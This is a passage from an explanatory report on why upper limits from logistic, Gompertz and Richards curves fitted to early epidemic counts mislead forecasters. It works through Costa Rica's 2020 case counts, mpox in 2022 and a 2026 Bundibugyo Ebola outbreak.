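The Gompertz errors are more informative because M depends exponentially on r/c. The fitted values were r = 1.5 and c = 0.2 per week, so M is C(0) multiplied by e^7.5. An error of 1% in c alone would change M by about 7%. At the highest noise level, Liyanage and colleagues give ranges of 1.46 to 1.54 for r and 0.194 to 0.205 for c. The limit calculated from the two low ends differs by less than 4% from the limit calculated from the two high ends. If one parameter is high and the other low, the two possible limits differ by a factor of 2.3. When the data cover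 a complete epidemic, r and c must rise or fall together for the fitted curve to end at the observed total. Early data do not include that total, so narrow ranges for r and c do not guarantee a narrow range for M.

### A test on a computed curve

To test his hypothesis that the first 20 to 35 days are enough, Villalobos Arias generated points from a curve with known parameters, fitted the early part, and measured the largest relative error in the prediction.

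| Days used | GL | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| 35 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

He concluded that the Gompertz curve seems to guarantee better predictions because it has fewer parameters. The errors look small for 25 days of data, but the test was much easier than a real forecast. He describes no noise in the test curve, and without noise the correct parameters would give an error of zero. The errors in the table therefore come from the computer search, which stopped before it found those parameters. That would also explain why the Gompertz error rises slightly between 30 and 35 days of data, since the search can stop in a different place each time.

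The GL test curve was not at an early stage either. Its parameters are M = 2,000, a = 0.05, b = −2 and α = 10, if we convert the signs as his other fits require. The curve starts at 28% of its limit on day 0, passes its peak in daily cases on day 6 and reaches 68% of the limit by day 25. By then g is below 0.02 per day, so even a poor estimate of the decline rate would give roughly the right M. The result shows that the search usually works, but it does not test the hypothesis that 25 days of noisy counts from a growing outbreak can determine M.

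### Profile likelihoods

A forecaster can check whether a particular series determines M by calculating a profile likelihood. For each of a wide range of values of M, the computer finds the best values for the other parameters and records how probable the data are under the resulting curve. The data determine M if this probability has a sharp peak, but not if it stays nearly level over a wide range. The table of day-15 counts gives a rough version of this profile, which falls away at low values of M and stays almost flat at high values.

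Simpson, Browning and colleagues (2022) used profile likelihoods in *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models* to study the regrowth of a coral reef. After a disturbance reduced hard coral to a few per cent of the area, the coral took more than a decade to recover to about 80%. The logistic model had no identifiability problems with these data, but the Gompertz and Richards models did, even though the series covers most of the S-shaped curve. With the Gompertz model, the estimated time scale of regrowth was 625 days if the initial density was estimated from the data and 1,429 days if its uncertainty was ignored. Epidemic forecasters face the same choice when they decide whether to fix C(0) at the first reported count.

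The logistic passes this kind of test more easily because its fixed shape makes its parameter estimates more precise. Those estimates can still be wrong, as the cell cultures showed.

When the profile for M is flat on its upper side, a valid range for M has no upper end. Simpson and Maclaren cite econometrics work showing that valid ranges for poorly identified parameters must usually be unbounded, unless the analyst adds an outside constraint. A range given as "estimate plus or minus two standard deviations" is always finite, so it cannot be right in such cases. For an epidemic, the obvious constraint is population size, but a range from 5,000 cases to the whole country is not much use for planning.

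### How much of the curve is enough

*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) reports on a simulation study of 40,000 logistic fits by Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker. If the data cover about half the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%, the fitted limit is accurate to within 20% at a confidence level of 95%. Covering half of a logistic curve requires data up to the peak in daily cases. This accuracy estimate also assumes that the process is logistic, which is doubtful for an epidemic.

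Modis warns that logistic fits tend to level off too early and too low, and that noise makes this worse. He compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights and keeping the highest limit that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, found the opposite bias in Chinese provinces, where limits fitted after about ten days were usually 10 to 50 times too high. The difference probably comes from their equation, which is not the usual logistic despite the title. Its early growth follows a power of time, as in a GLM with p below 1, and g falls even without a limit.

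They recommend trusting a fitted limit only when it is less than three times the current count. Gompertz and logistic curves both reach that ratio shortly before the peak in daily cases, so the rule means waiting almost until the peak. The ratio also depends on the fitted limit, which may itself be wrong. On 27 March 2020 their fit for Brazil gave a limit of 5,288 cases, only 1.55 times the count at the time. Their table does not mark this limit as unreliable, but Brazil went on to report millions of cases.

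## How the fitted limit moved in Costa Rica, March and April 2020

Villalobos Arias's paper prints Costa Rica's case counts and also the upper limit, M, that he got each day as new counts came in. A reader can therefore see which days moved the limit. These are the cumulative counts he used:

| Date | C | Date | C | Date | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 1 | 15 March | 35 | 24 March | 177 |
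| 7 March | 5 | 16 March | 41 | 25 March | 201 |
| 8 March | 9 | 17 March | 50 | 26 March | 231 |
| 9 March | 13 | 18 March | 69 | 27 March | 263 |
| 10 March | 17 | 19 March | 87 | 28 March | 295 |
| 11 March | 22 | 20 March | 113 | 29 March | 314 |
| 12 March | 23 | 21 March | 117 | 30 March | 330 |
| 13 March | 26 | 22 March | 134 | 31 March | 347 |
| 14 March | 27 | 23 March | 158 | 1 April | 375 |

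The official series that Costa Rica's Ministerio de Salud (2020) published in May differs by at most four cases in the first five days and is identical from 11 March on. Such small differences would hardly affect a least-squares fit to cumulative counts.

The next table gives the limits from the daily refits. The counts for 2 to 5 April come from the ministry's series.

| Data up to | New cases | C | Gompertz M | GL M | Gompertz M ÷ C |
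|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | 24 | 158 | 2,162 | 1,983 | 13.7 |
| 24 March | 19 | 177 | 1,445 | 1,359 | 8.2 |
| 25 March | 24 | 201 | 1,310 | 1,274 | 6.5 |
| 26 March | 30 | 231 | 1,583 | 1,505 | 6.9 |
| 27 March | 32 | 263 | 2,048 | 1,974 | 7.8 |
| 28 March | 32 | 295 | 2,426 | 2,343 | 8.2 |
| 29 March | 19 | 314 | 1,743 | 1,730 | 5.6 |
| 30 March | 16 | 330 | 1,193 | 1,185 | 3.6 |
| 31 March | 17 | 347 | 924 | 922 | 2.7 |
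| 1 April | 28 | 375 | 887 | 886 | 2.4 |
| 2 April | 21 | 396 | 829 | 828 | 2.1 |
| 3 April | 20 | 416 | 788 | 789 | 1.9 |
| 4 April | 19 | 435 | 761 | 761 | 1.7 |
| 5 April | 19 | 454 | 744 | 743 | 1.6 |

The Gompertz limit fell by a third on 24 March, after daily new cases dropped from 24 to 19. It then nearly doubled in three days and fell by 62% in the next three. For a hospital planner, the forecast of total cases would have been 2,426 on 28 March and 887 on 1 April.

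### The rise and fall by hand

On a Gompertz curve the growth rate g should fall by the same proportion every day. In Costa Rica it didn't fall between 24 and 28 March. The logarithm of the count rose by 0.114 on the first day and 0.115 on the last, and by more on the days between. With a decline rate c of 0.06, g should have dropped by about a fifth over that time. Only a slower decline could fit the new counts, and that means a higher limit.

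Then growth slowed abruptly. It had averaged 0.128 per day over the four days to 28 March, and over the next four it averaged

g = (ln 375 − ln 295) / 4 ≈ 0.060 per day.

The Gompertz formula M = C exp(g/c) turns these two growth rates into limits. If c is 0.06 on both dates,

28 March: M = 295 × exp(0.1277 / 0.06) ≈ 2,480

1 April: M = 375 × exp(0.0600 / 0.06) ≈ 1,020

The published limit fell from 2,426 to 887, so halving g is enough to produce most of the drop. The count rose by 27% over the four days, which alone would have raised M by 27%, but the multiplier exp(g/c) fell from 8.4 to 2.7.

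This calculation is rough because a four-day average is somewhat higher than the growth rate on the last day if growth is slowing, and because the actual fits did not keep c at 0.06. The fitted c was about 0.06 on 28 March but had risen to 0.078 by 1 April, which accounts for much of the remaining difference. Using 0.078 on both dates gives limits of about 1,520 and 810, a fall of 47% instead of 59%, still from the change in g alone.

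### Why the two curves agree

The Gompertz and GL limits were 8% apart on 23 March and one case apart on 1 April. Villalobos Arias notes that the two had been converging. This convergence does not necessarily mean that the two methods confirm each other.

The GL fit for 1 April has an α of 1,024, which makes it practically a Gompertz curve. The agreement between the two fitted limits, 887 and 886, therefore does not independently support either one. If the outbreak did not follow a Gompertz curve, both limits were wrong.

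Other countries showed the same pattern. Rypdal and Rypdal fitted the Richards form to countries that had come through their first wave, and typically found values of ν close to zero, which correspond to a large α. They therefore dropped the exponent and used the Gompertz curve.

To redraw the fitted curve, we have to make the printed a positive. With a = 0.078, b = −4.916 and α = 1,024, the curve is practically the same as

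C(t) = 886 exp(−7.5 exp(−0.078t))

This curve fits the counts best if day 0 is 4 March, two days before the first case in the series. It then gives 280 total cases for 28 March and 381 for 1 April, compared with 295 and 375 reported. According to this fit, daily cases had already peaked, because the peak comes at a total of 326 cases, which Costa Rica passed between 29 and 30 March.

### R-squared and the 7% band

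The published R-squared for the GL fit of 1 April is 0.9986. The redrawn curve has an R-squared of about 0.997 by the usual formula. Measuring the spread of the counts from zero instead of from their mean gives almost exactly the published value, so the software may have calculated it that way. Both values look excellent, but a forecaster could not have told from either that the fitted limit had been 2.7 times as high four days earlier.

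Villalobos Arias also drew a 7% error band around his forecast, based on his prediction tests with a computed curve and the Chinese and South Korean data. For a limit of 886, the band runs from 824 to 948. The refit of 2 April gave 829, just inside the band. By 3 April, two days of new data had lowered the limit to 788, below the band. The limit fitted on 30 March, 1,193, was well above it.

The band came from errors in predicted counts over the weeks after a fit, and for that purpose it was not far off. The redrawn curve gives these forecasts from 1 April:

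| Date | Forecast | Official count | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | 543 | 502 | 8% |
| 18 April | 708 | 655 | 8% |
| 4 May | 831 | 742 | 12% |

An error of 12% after almost five weeks is respectable, but that kind of test follows one fit forward. It doesn't measure how much the limit changes when the forecaster refits the curve, which was the much larger uncertainty in Costa Rica. A band covering the limits fitted over the previous ten days would have had to run from below 900 to above 2,400.

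### Government measures or reporting noise

Villalobos Arias suggests that the limit fell over time "possibly due to the measures taken by the country's Government". The dates make this plausible. Barboza, Vásquez and colleagues (2021), in *The role of mobility and sanitary measures on Covid-19 in Costa Rica*, list the measures and compare case counts with Google's data on people's movements. Between 10 and 22 March the government cancelled mass events and closed schools, bars and the borders. From 23 March it closed beaches and churches and restricted driving at night. Changes in movement showed up in the case counts seven or eight days later, so a slowdown beginning on 29 March would reflect people's movements around 21 or 22 March, when the first set of measures was in force.

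The measures cannot explain why the limit rose from 1,310 to 2,426 between 25 and 28 March, because the government was tightening them throughout and the effects of the first closures should already have started to appear. Grouping the new cases into four-day periods shows why the limit rose.

| Period | New cases |
|---|---|
| 21–24 March | 64 |
| 25–28 March | 118 |
| 29 March–1 April | 80 |
| 2–5 April | 79 |
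| 6–9 April | 85 |
| 10–13 April | 73 |
| 14–17 April | 37 |
| 18–21 April | 20 |

The fitted limit peaked on the last day of a period of unusually high case counts. Before and after that period, Costa Rica reported 64 to 85 cases every four days. A forecaster can't tell from the daily counts whether the rise came from a real increase in infections a week earlier or from a few large batches of test results.

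Chance alone could explain the drop from 118 to 80. If cases were independent, the counts for two such periods would typically differ by about 14, so a difference of 38 would be unlikely. But real case counts vary more than that. If the variance is three times the mean, the typical difference is about 24, and a drop of 38 would not be unusual.

The limit also depends heavily on when a few cases enter the count. If the ministry had reported 12 of the 32 cases of 28 March a day later, the totals for all other days would be the same. But the hand calculation with c = 0.06 would give a limit of about 2,000 for 28 March and 1,210 for 1 April, a fall of 39% instead of 59%. A delay of that size is quite possible in a series that had dropped from 26 new cases to 4 overnight the weekend before.

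Noise is unlikely to explain the whole decline in the fitted limit, M, though. If the low counts of 29 to 31 March had been a weekend backlog, the missing cases would have arrived later that week and pushed growth back up. Instead, new cases stayed at around 20 a day until mid-April and then fell further. The outbreak was most likely slowing, perhaps because of the measures. A burst of reports probably hid this for a few days, so the later fall in M greatly exaggerated the slowdown.

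Barboza and colleagues offer only weak support for a policy effect in late March. They used several statistical methods to look for dates when the pattern of daily counts changed. The methods agreed on mid-April and June, but not on late March. An earlier change may have gone undetected because there were only a few weeks of small, noisy counts. After 18 April, daily cases were on average 54% below what their model projected from the earlier data, with a 95% range of 35% to 71%. They attribute this drop to the restrictions of 3 to 12 April, around Holy Week, when the government at one point suspended all car traffic and public transport.

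By 5 April the fitted limit M seemed to be settling, having fallen by 58, 41, 27 and 17 cases on successive days. The last limit, 744, turned out to be a good estimate of where the first wave would flatten out. But with a lag of a week, the Holy Week restrictions could not have affected the counts before about 10 April. The plateau resulted partly from those restrictions, whose effects were not yet in the data, so some of the estimate's accuracy was luck.

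More fundamentally, the policy explanation conflicts with Villalobos Arias's hypothesis that the first 20 to 35 days contain the parameters of the whole curve. If a government can lower M by closing schools, then M is not a fixed property of the outbreak that can be estimated from early counts. He partly allows for this by making his forecast limit of about 1,000 cases conditional on the situation staying as it was, but the situation soon changed.

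### After the first wave

From 17 April to 4 May, Costa Rica reported fewer than ten new cases on every day but one. The total rose from 742 on 4 May to 755 the next day, passing the limit of 744 exactly a month after the fit. According to The Tico Times' *Coronavirus in Costa Rica* (2020), 12 of the 13 new cases that day were people detained over their immigration status, a cluster that no one could have predicted by fitting a curve to national totals.

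The government began lifting restrictions on 1 May. On 19 May, with the count at 882, the health minister, Daniel Salas, told reporters that weekly cases were rising and called the increase "worrying", The Tico Times reported. The next day, 15 new cases brought the total to 897, above the upper limit of 887 from the 1 April fit. Costa Rica reached 1,000 cases, the rounded forecast, on 28 May, eight weeks after the forecast was made, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica reaches 1,000 total coronavirus cases; 65% recovered* (2020).

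By early summer, the case total had passed even the highest limit in the table, 2,426. It was 4,024 on 2 July, when the ministry declared community transmission in the capital region because it could no longer trace the source of most new infections. Barboza and colleagues found that daily cases after 19 June were almost five times what their model projected from the preceding two months. They point to the gradual reopening, outbreaks at farms and processing plants near the northern border, and social gatherings, but they could not separate the effects of these causes.

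Costa Rica had recorded 164,607 cases by 26 December 2020, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2021), and 177,614 by 8 January 2021, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica coronavirus updates for Friday, January 8* (2021). The total at the end of 2020 was therefore between these two figures, which makes it more than 220 times the limit fitted on 5 April and at least 67 times the one fitted on 28 March.

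The true gap was probably even wider. Evans-Meza, Bonilla-Carrión and Salvatierra-Durán (2021), in *Una pandemia en perspectiva No 40*, report that the share of positive tests was above 10% for all of 2020 except the first three months, and mostly between 30% and 50%. A share that high suggests the laboratories were testing mainly people who were clearly ill and missing many mild infections. The share was still low in March and April, when Villalobos Arias was fitting his curves, so a shortage of tests is unlikely to have caused the April slowdown.

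## Error ranges and the choice of curve

The usual 95% range around the fitted limit M describes how precisely the data determine M if the outbreak follows the fitted curve to the end. The calculation starts from that curve, assumes random noise of about the size seen in the data, and works out how far M moves when the noise changes. Readers tend to take the range to mean that the final count has a 95% chance of falling inside it, which is a much stronger claim than the calculation supports.

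The error range around a fitted upper limit doesn't account for the chance that a different equation may describe the outbreak better, or that the response to the disease may change after the last day of data. Errors in the counts can also carry over from one day to the next, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. Collecting more data narrows the range whether or not the curve is right.

A range around an S-shaped curve also stops widening once the curve has nearly levelled off. The uncertainty about the count is then just the uncertainty about M, so the range for next January is almost the same as the range for the January after. Real uncertainty about an epidemic grows with time, at least while the virus is still spreading.

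### One misreported day

Suppose a laboratory wrongly reports ten extra cases on the second day of a series, and nobody corrects the mistake.

| Day | True new cases | Reported new cases | True C | Reported C | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| 3 | 22 | 22 | 62 | 72 | +10 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 86 | 96 | +10 |
| 5 | 26 | 26 | 112 | 122 | +10 |

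One wrong number in the daily series produces four wrong numbers in the cumulative series. Ordinary least squares treats these four errors as independent, although they all repeat the same mistake. Chance variation in the daily counts carries over in the same way.

The effect on an error range can be calculated for a simple case in which each day's count differs from its expected value by an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The cumulative count on day n contains n of these errors, so its standard deviation is σ√n. The cumulative counts for days m and n, where m is the earlier day, share m errors, so their correlation is √(m/n), which is 0.98 for days 24 and 25.

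Suppose an outbreak produces 100 cases a day on average for 25 days, with a standard deviation of 20, and a forecaster wants to estimate the average. The mean of the daily counts has a standard error of 20/√25 = 4 cases. A least-squares straight line from zero, fitted to the cumulative counts, gives a nearly as precise estimate, with a true standard error of 4.3. But the usual formula, which assumes independent errors, gives a standard error of about 0.44. The resulting range is ten times too narrow, so a nominal 95% range would contain the true average only about one time in seven.

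The calculated standard error is too small, and the gap widens as the series gets longer. In this example the true standard error is roughly 2√n times the calculated one, where n is the number of days, so the factor is about 10 after 25 days and 20 after 100.

In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) tested the same mistake on a transmission model. They simulated 39-week outbreaks, with 500 data sets at each of three noise levels. They then fitted the model both to the weekly new cases and to the running totals to estimate R₀, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. On average, both kinds of data gave fairly accurate estimates. However, the running totals gave much narrower error ranges, which contained the true value only about 25% of the time when they should have done so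 99% of the time.

The fits to running totals also greatly underestimated the reporting noise, because summing the counts had smoothed it out. King and colleagues found the same narrowing of error ranges with real Ebola counts from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014. They recommend never fitting a model to cumulative data. Their simulations concern R₀, not the upper limit M, but least squares assumes independent errors in both cases.

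Health authorities don't always publish usable daily counts. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number*, another study of the 2014 epidemic, also rejects standard least squares for cumulative data. Its case updates came two to nine days apart, so it divided the new cases in each interval by the number of days. A forecaster with an incomplete series of cumulative totals can usually do the same.

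### Ten weeks of mpox

Fitting new cases removes most of the carried-over error, but it does not help if the curve is wrong. Chowell and colleagues demonstrate their software on weekly new cases from the 2022 US mpox epidemic. They fit a Richards curve and a GLM, and calculate 95% ranges for M with a bootstrap.

| Data used | M, Richards | M, GLM |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 weeks, to the week of 14 July | 8,300–11,000 | 120,000–170,000 |
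| First 12 weeks, to the week of 28 July | | 20,000–29,000 |
| All 32 weeks, to the week of 15 December | 28,000–30,000 | 28,000–30,000 |

By 10 May 2023 the CDC, the US public health agency, had received reports of 30,395 cases. The top of the ten-week Richards range is just over a third of that number, and the bottom of the GLM range is four times as high. Both ranges came from the same ten weekly counts, and either alone would have looked reasonably precise, since its upper end is only about 1.3 or 1.4 times its lower end.

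Choosing the curve that fitted the data more closely would have given the worse forecast. Over the ten weeks of data, the Richards curve missed the weekly counts by 12 cases on average and the GLM missed them by 19. Over the next four weeks, the average errors were 1,960 cases a week for the Richards curve and 1,240 for the GLM. None of the four weekly counts fell inside the Richards curve's 95% range, and only one fell inside the GLM's.

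Both forecasts were too low, even though the GLM's fitted upper limit was several times the eventual total. A fitted curve can therefore greatly overestimate the final total and still underestimate next month's count.

The early Richards fit also had the wrong shape. Its exponent ν was between 1.2 and 2.1, which means that weekly cases peak when the cumulative count reaches 52–58% of M and that the epidemic ends fairly abruptly. With all 32 weeks of data, ν was between 0.32 and 0.40, the peak came at 42–43% of M, and the decline was slower. The ten-week bootstrap showed little sign of this error because it generated all its simulated epidemics from the early fitted curve.

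Two more weeks of data lowered the GLM's estimated limit from at least 120,000 cases to between 20,000 and 29,000. The twelve-week series ended just before cases peaked in early August. The forecast from those twelve weeks tracked the next four weeks well, and the final count was only slightly above its range for the limit.

No single curve is a safe default. *Model Selection and Evaluation Based on Emerging Infectious Disease Data Sets* fitted several curves to the 2014 Ebola counts and found that the best one differed between countries. The Richards curve was best for Liberia and Sierra Leone, while a Gompertz curve could put the turning point too early. An error range from one curve leaves out the uncertainty about which curve is right, and including that uncertainty increased the standard errors in this study.

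### Five fits to the 2026 Ebola counts

The Bundibugyo outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo combines all these problems. Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, fitted four kinds of curve to 21 cumulative counts of confirmed cases from official situation reports. The counts rise from 8 on 14 May to 2,073 on 14 July.

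The paper gives the root mean square error (RMSE) of each fit, which is the square root of the average squared gap between the counts and the curve. It does not give R-squared, but we can approximate it from the 13 counts in the main table, which have a standard deviation of about 658 cases. If the full series has a similar spread, R-squared is about 1 − (RMSE/658)².

| Curve | M | RMSE (cases) | R-squared (calculated here) | AICc |
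|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | none | 128.0 | 0.962 | 270.8 |
| Logistic | 2,435 | 55.9 | 0.993 | 239.1 |
| Gompertz | 3,512 | 34.1 | 0.997 | 218.4 |
| Richards, shape restricted | 3,486 | 34.4 | 0.997 | 222.2 |
| Richards, shape unrestricted | over 24,000 | 18.9 | 0.999 | about 197 (calculated here) |

The curve with the smallest errors has an upper limit about seven times as high as the Gompertz curve's and ten times as high as the logistic's. Even an R-squared as high as 0.997 for the Gompertz curve did not rule out another 20,000 cases.

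Mwenebitu and colleagues ranked the Gompertz curve first because they had required the Richards shape parameter s to be at least 0.01, to exclude solutions they considered biologically implausible. The fitted value of s was exactly 0.01, where a Richards curve is practically a Gompertz curve. The agreement between the two limits of about 3,500 is therefore not evidence that either is correct, and the same is true of the matching limits in Costa Rica.

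Without the restriction, s came out at −0.66. In the notation of the GL curve, s is 1/α, so no positive α can produce this shape. The curve has the form

C(t) = M(1 − 0.66 exp(−r(t − t₀)))^1.5

where t₀ is the day of the peak and the exponent 1.5 is 1/0.66, rounded. The expression in brackets starts at zero and at first rises in proportion to time, so the count grows roughly as time to the power of 1.5. Daily cases peak when the count reaches about 20% of M. With a limit above 24,000, that would be at nearly 5,000 cases or more, so the peak was still to come in mid-July. On the Gompertz curve, daily cases had already peaked around 26 June.

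A negative s is not clearly implausible. The von Bertalanffy curve, which describes animal growth, has an s of −1/3. A negative s also describes slower-than-exponential growth, which Chowell and colleagues expect of Ebola.

A curve with no limit at all fits these data well, too. If t is the number of the situation report, as in the study, the 13 counts lie close to

C(t) = 4.25(t + 1)^1.5

This formula, worked out by hand for this report from the 13 counts up to 14 July, has an RMSE of about 25 cases on those counts, compared with about 39 for the published Gompertz curve. This is not a fair comparison of the models, because the formula's exponent comes from the unrestricted Richards fit, but it means that the data contained no clear sign of an upper limit.

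### Two ranges that do not overlap

For 14 January 2027, the logistic curve gave 2,435 cases, with a 95% range of 2,182 to 2,722. The Gompertz curve gave 3,508, with a range of 3,049 to 4,110. The two ranges don't overlap, so at most one can contain the eventual count. The top of the Gompertz range is 1.35 times the bottom, while the choice of curve in the table above changes M by a factor of ten.

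Mwenebitu and colleagues calculated the ranges with a residual bootstrap. They took the gaps between the counts and the fitted curve, assigned them to days at random, refitted the curve, and repeated this 2,000 times. The procedure assumes the gaps are interchangeable, but gaps in the same direction came in runs. The Gompertz curve was almost 60 cases too low on 8 and 13 June, between 25 and 51 too high on 23 June, 27 June and 3 July, and about 50 too low on 14 July. Random reassignment breaks up these runs, so errors that had pushed the curve in one direction for a week or more mostly cancel out.

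The gap between the curve and the reported count on the last day matters most for a forecast. Both curves were already below the reported count when the forecast began, at 1,992 cases for the logistic and 2,024 for the Gompertz. The lower end of the logistic range, 2,182, allowed for only 109 more cases in six months, fewer than the outbreak was adding every three days.

### The slowdown was fading

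The fitted Gompertz curve has a decline rate c of 0.034, so g should have fallen by 44% between the two-week periods below, but it fell by 20%.

| Period | Count at start | Count at end | Reported g per day | g on the Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–27 June | 782 | 1,274 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| 30 June–14 July | 1,406 | 2,073 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The midpoints of the two periods are 17 days apart, so the 20% fall corresponds to a decline rate of about 0.0135 per day, well under half the fitted value. In May and early June, g had fallen much faster. The least-squares fit used one constant rate for the whole series, so the rate was too low for the beginning and too high for the weeks that mattered most to the forecast.

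M depends exponentially on g/c, so the two values of c give very different limits. With the growth rate of the last two weeks, a c of 0.034 gives a limit of about 3,900, and a c of 0.0135 gives about 13,500. The higher number is not a reliable forecast either, because the calculation gives about 10,000 if it uses the growth rates of 13–18 June and 8–14 July instead. But a forecaster who compared the recent decline in g with the fitted c would have had reason to distrust a limit near 3,500.

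Daily new cases also differed from the fitted curve. Reported new cases averaged 39 a day over the four days to 27 June, 42 over the next six days, 53 over the next five and 47 over the last six. On the Gompertz curve, new cases should have fallen from a peak of 44 a day to about 40 a day in the last six days.

### Four refits that fell short

Mwenebitu and colleagues tested the Gompertz curve by refitting it to shorter series and comparing each forecast with the 2,073 cases reported on 14 July.

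| Data up to | Days ahead | Forecast for 14 July | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 22 | 1,514 | −27.0% |
| 27 June | 17 | 1,620 | −21.9% |
| 3 July | 11 | 1,820 | −12.2% |
| 8 July | 6 | 1,956 | −5.6% |

The errors shrink down the table, but each later forecast also had fewer days to cover. By 8 July the count was already 1,792, so most of the 14 July total was known. The forecast made that day, only six days ahead, missed 117 of the 281 cases still to come, or 42%. The same calculation gives 46% for the 3 July forecast and 57% for the 27 June forecast.

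All four forecasts were too low, as one would expect if the fitted c was too high for recent weeks. Mwenebitu and colleagues point out that the four tests share a target date and much of their data, so they are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be. The researchers also left out earlier starting dates because the fitted limits were poorly constrained there, so the test covers only the period in which the method was fairly stable.

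### The count after 14 July

The confirmed total passed the Gompertz forecast for January within sixteen days. The table compares the reported counts with the published Gompertz curve and the hand-fitted power curve, both extended without refitting.

| Date | Confirmed cases | New cases per day since the previous row | Gompertz curve | 4.25(t + 1)^1.5 | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
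| 14 July | 2,073 | | 2,024 | 2,075 | Mwenebitu and colleagues |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 96 | 2,550 | 2,930 | Langtree |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 81 | 3,090 | 4,570 | WHO |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 72 | 3,400 | 7,500 | WHO |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 69 | 3,490 | 10,960 | WHO |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 62 | 3,500 | 12,290 | WHO |

*Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (Langtree, 2026), a running summary based on WHO's figures, gives a count for 30 July that was already above the central Gompertz value of 3,508. By 26 August the total was 41% above the upper end of the Gompertz range, and by 2 December it was three times that upper end.

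The reconciliation of 22 July added older cases to the records, which explains part of the jump in late July. A forecaster working on 14 July could not have known about these cases, but the forecast would have been much too low even without them. If all 1,532 cases added between 14 and 30 July are excluded, the December total is still about 11,000. The Gompertz curve allowed for fewer than 1,500 further cases in all, and nearly 9,000 were reported after 30 July alone.

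Mwenebitu and colleagues also made a projection using a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve, with the count rising by 47.6 cases a day, the average for the first half of July. It gave 10,839 cases by 14 January 2027, the highest of their three projections, but the outbreak had passed that number by 17 November. For 2 December the line gives about 8,800 cases, which is 30% too low, compared with 72% too low for the Gompertz curve.

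The power curve came within about 2% of the December count, which was partly luck. It was 21% too low in late August, and by December it was rising by 91 cases a day while the reported count was rising by 62. If that continues, the curve will soon be too high. The unrestricted Richards limit of over 24,000 may also be too high, but we can't tell yet because the outbreak has not ended.

Mwenebitu and colleagues state that their limits should not be interpreted as forecasts of the final total, that the final size was "not identifiable" from the data up to 14 July, and that the projections were not upper bounds. They add that much higher counts in August would strengthen the evidence that their curves predicted too few cases. Their paper appeared on 6 October, when the count was already more than twice the top of the Gompertz range. A reader who took the range from the paper without these caveats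 would have been badly misled.

### New places and a changing response

A national curve adds up many local outbreaks. On 14 July the virus had reached 45 health zones in five provinces, and by 2 December it had reached 69 in eight. The July counts contained no information about how it would spread in places it had not yet reached. Mwenebitu and colleagues note that a slowdown in the national total can hide growth in some areas behind decline in others. In October, WHO reported that the outbreak was clearly slowing in some areas and still growing in others.

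The result nationally was a nearly steady flow of cases, with WHO reporting 475 new cases in one week and 487 two weeks later. When daily cases are constant, g still falls because the same number of new cases is a shrinking proportion of a growing total. Fitting an S-shaped curve assumes that this fall means the total is approaching a limit.

If the number of new cases per day is a constant k, the growth rate g is k/C, where C is the cumulative count, and g falls at a proportional rate equal to g. A Gompertz curve with the same count, growth rate and decline rate has c = g, and its upper limit is C exp(1), or about 2.7 times the current count. That limit would have been about 23,700 cases on 6 October and about 34,100 on 2 December. A forecaster who matches a Gompertz curve to the latest days in this way will always find that the outbreak is 37% complete, as long as cases keep arriving at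 a steady rate.

The outbreak's course also depends on what the response teams manage to do. In early December WHO reported that the teams were following up 79–84% of contacts each week, below the target of 95%, and that insecurity was rising in the affected areas. A bootstrap based on counts up to 14 July cannot account for such developments, because it varies the noise but assumes that the conditions behind the fitted curve stay the same.

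*Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* fits logistic curves to Liberia's 2014 Ebola counts and draws a related lesson. It argues that modellers should treat the effective number of susceptible people as changing, because people and governments react to an outbreak while it is under way. If that number changes, M changes too, and an error range around a fixed M does not account for this.

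A transmission model at least lets a forecaster make such assumptions explicit. Mooring, Koval and colleagues ran three-month projections for the CDC in June, varying the share of patients who are found and isolated (*Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, 2026). In one scenario, with 50 deaths by 24 May and 70% of patients isolated, about one simulation in 20 exceeded 10,000 cases. That result is also conditional, but a health ministry can check the assumed 70% against the share of patients it is actually isolating.

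## What a forecaster can take from an early fit

The upper limit of a fitted curve, M, is also conditional. It is the total number of cases the authorities will eventually report if growth keeps slowing as the curve describes. That will happen only if behaviour, government measures and testing together keep the growth rate g on the fitted path.

Health authorities would much prefer an unconditional forecast of the total. *The Difficulties of Predicting the Outbreak Sizes of Epidemics* (2005) reports WHO's view that forecasting will save the most lives when it can accurately predict an outbreak's final size. It adds that researchers find this notoriously difficult, even for the meningitis outbreaks that occur every year in West Africa.

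### Totals that M is easily mistaken for

Costa Rica's figures show how far apart the possible meanings of "total" can be.

| Total | Number |
|---|---|
| M fitted on 5 April 2020 | 744 reported cases |
| Reported when the first wave had flattened out, 4 May | 742 reported cases |
| Reported by 26 December 2020 | 164,607 reported cases |
| Immunity alone starts to shrink the epidemic | about 3.3 million infections |
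| The epidemic runs its course unchecked | about 4.7 million infections |

The last two rows apply the earlier SIR example, in which each case at first infects three others, to a population of five million. The share z that eventually catches the disease satisfies z = 1 − exp(−3z), which gives 94%. The epidemic continues after two thirds have caught the disease because the people who are infected at that point go on to infect others.

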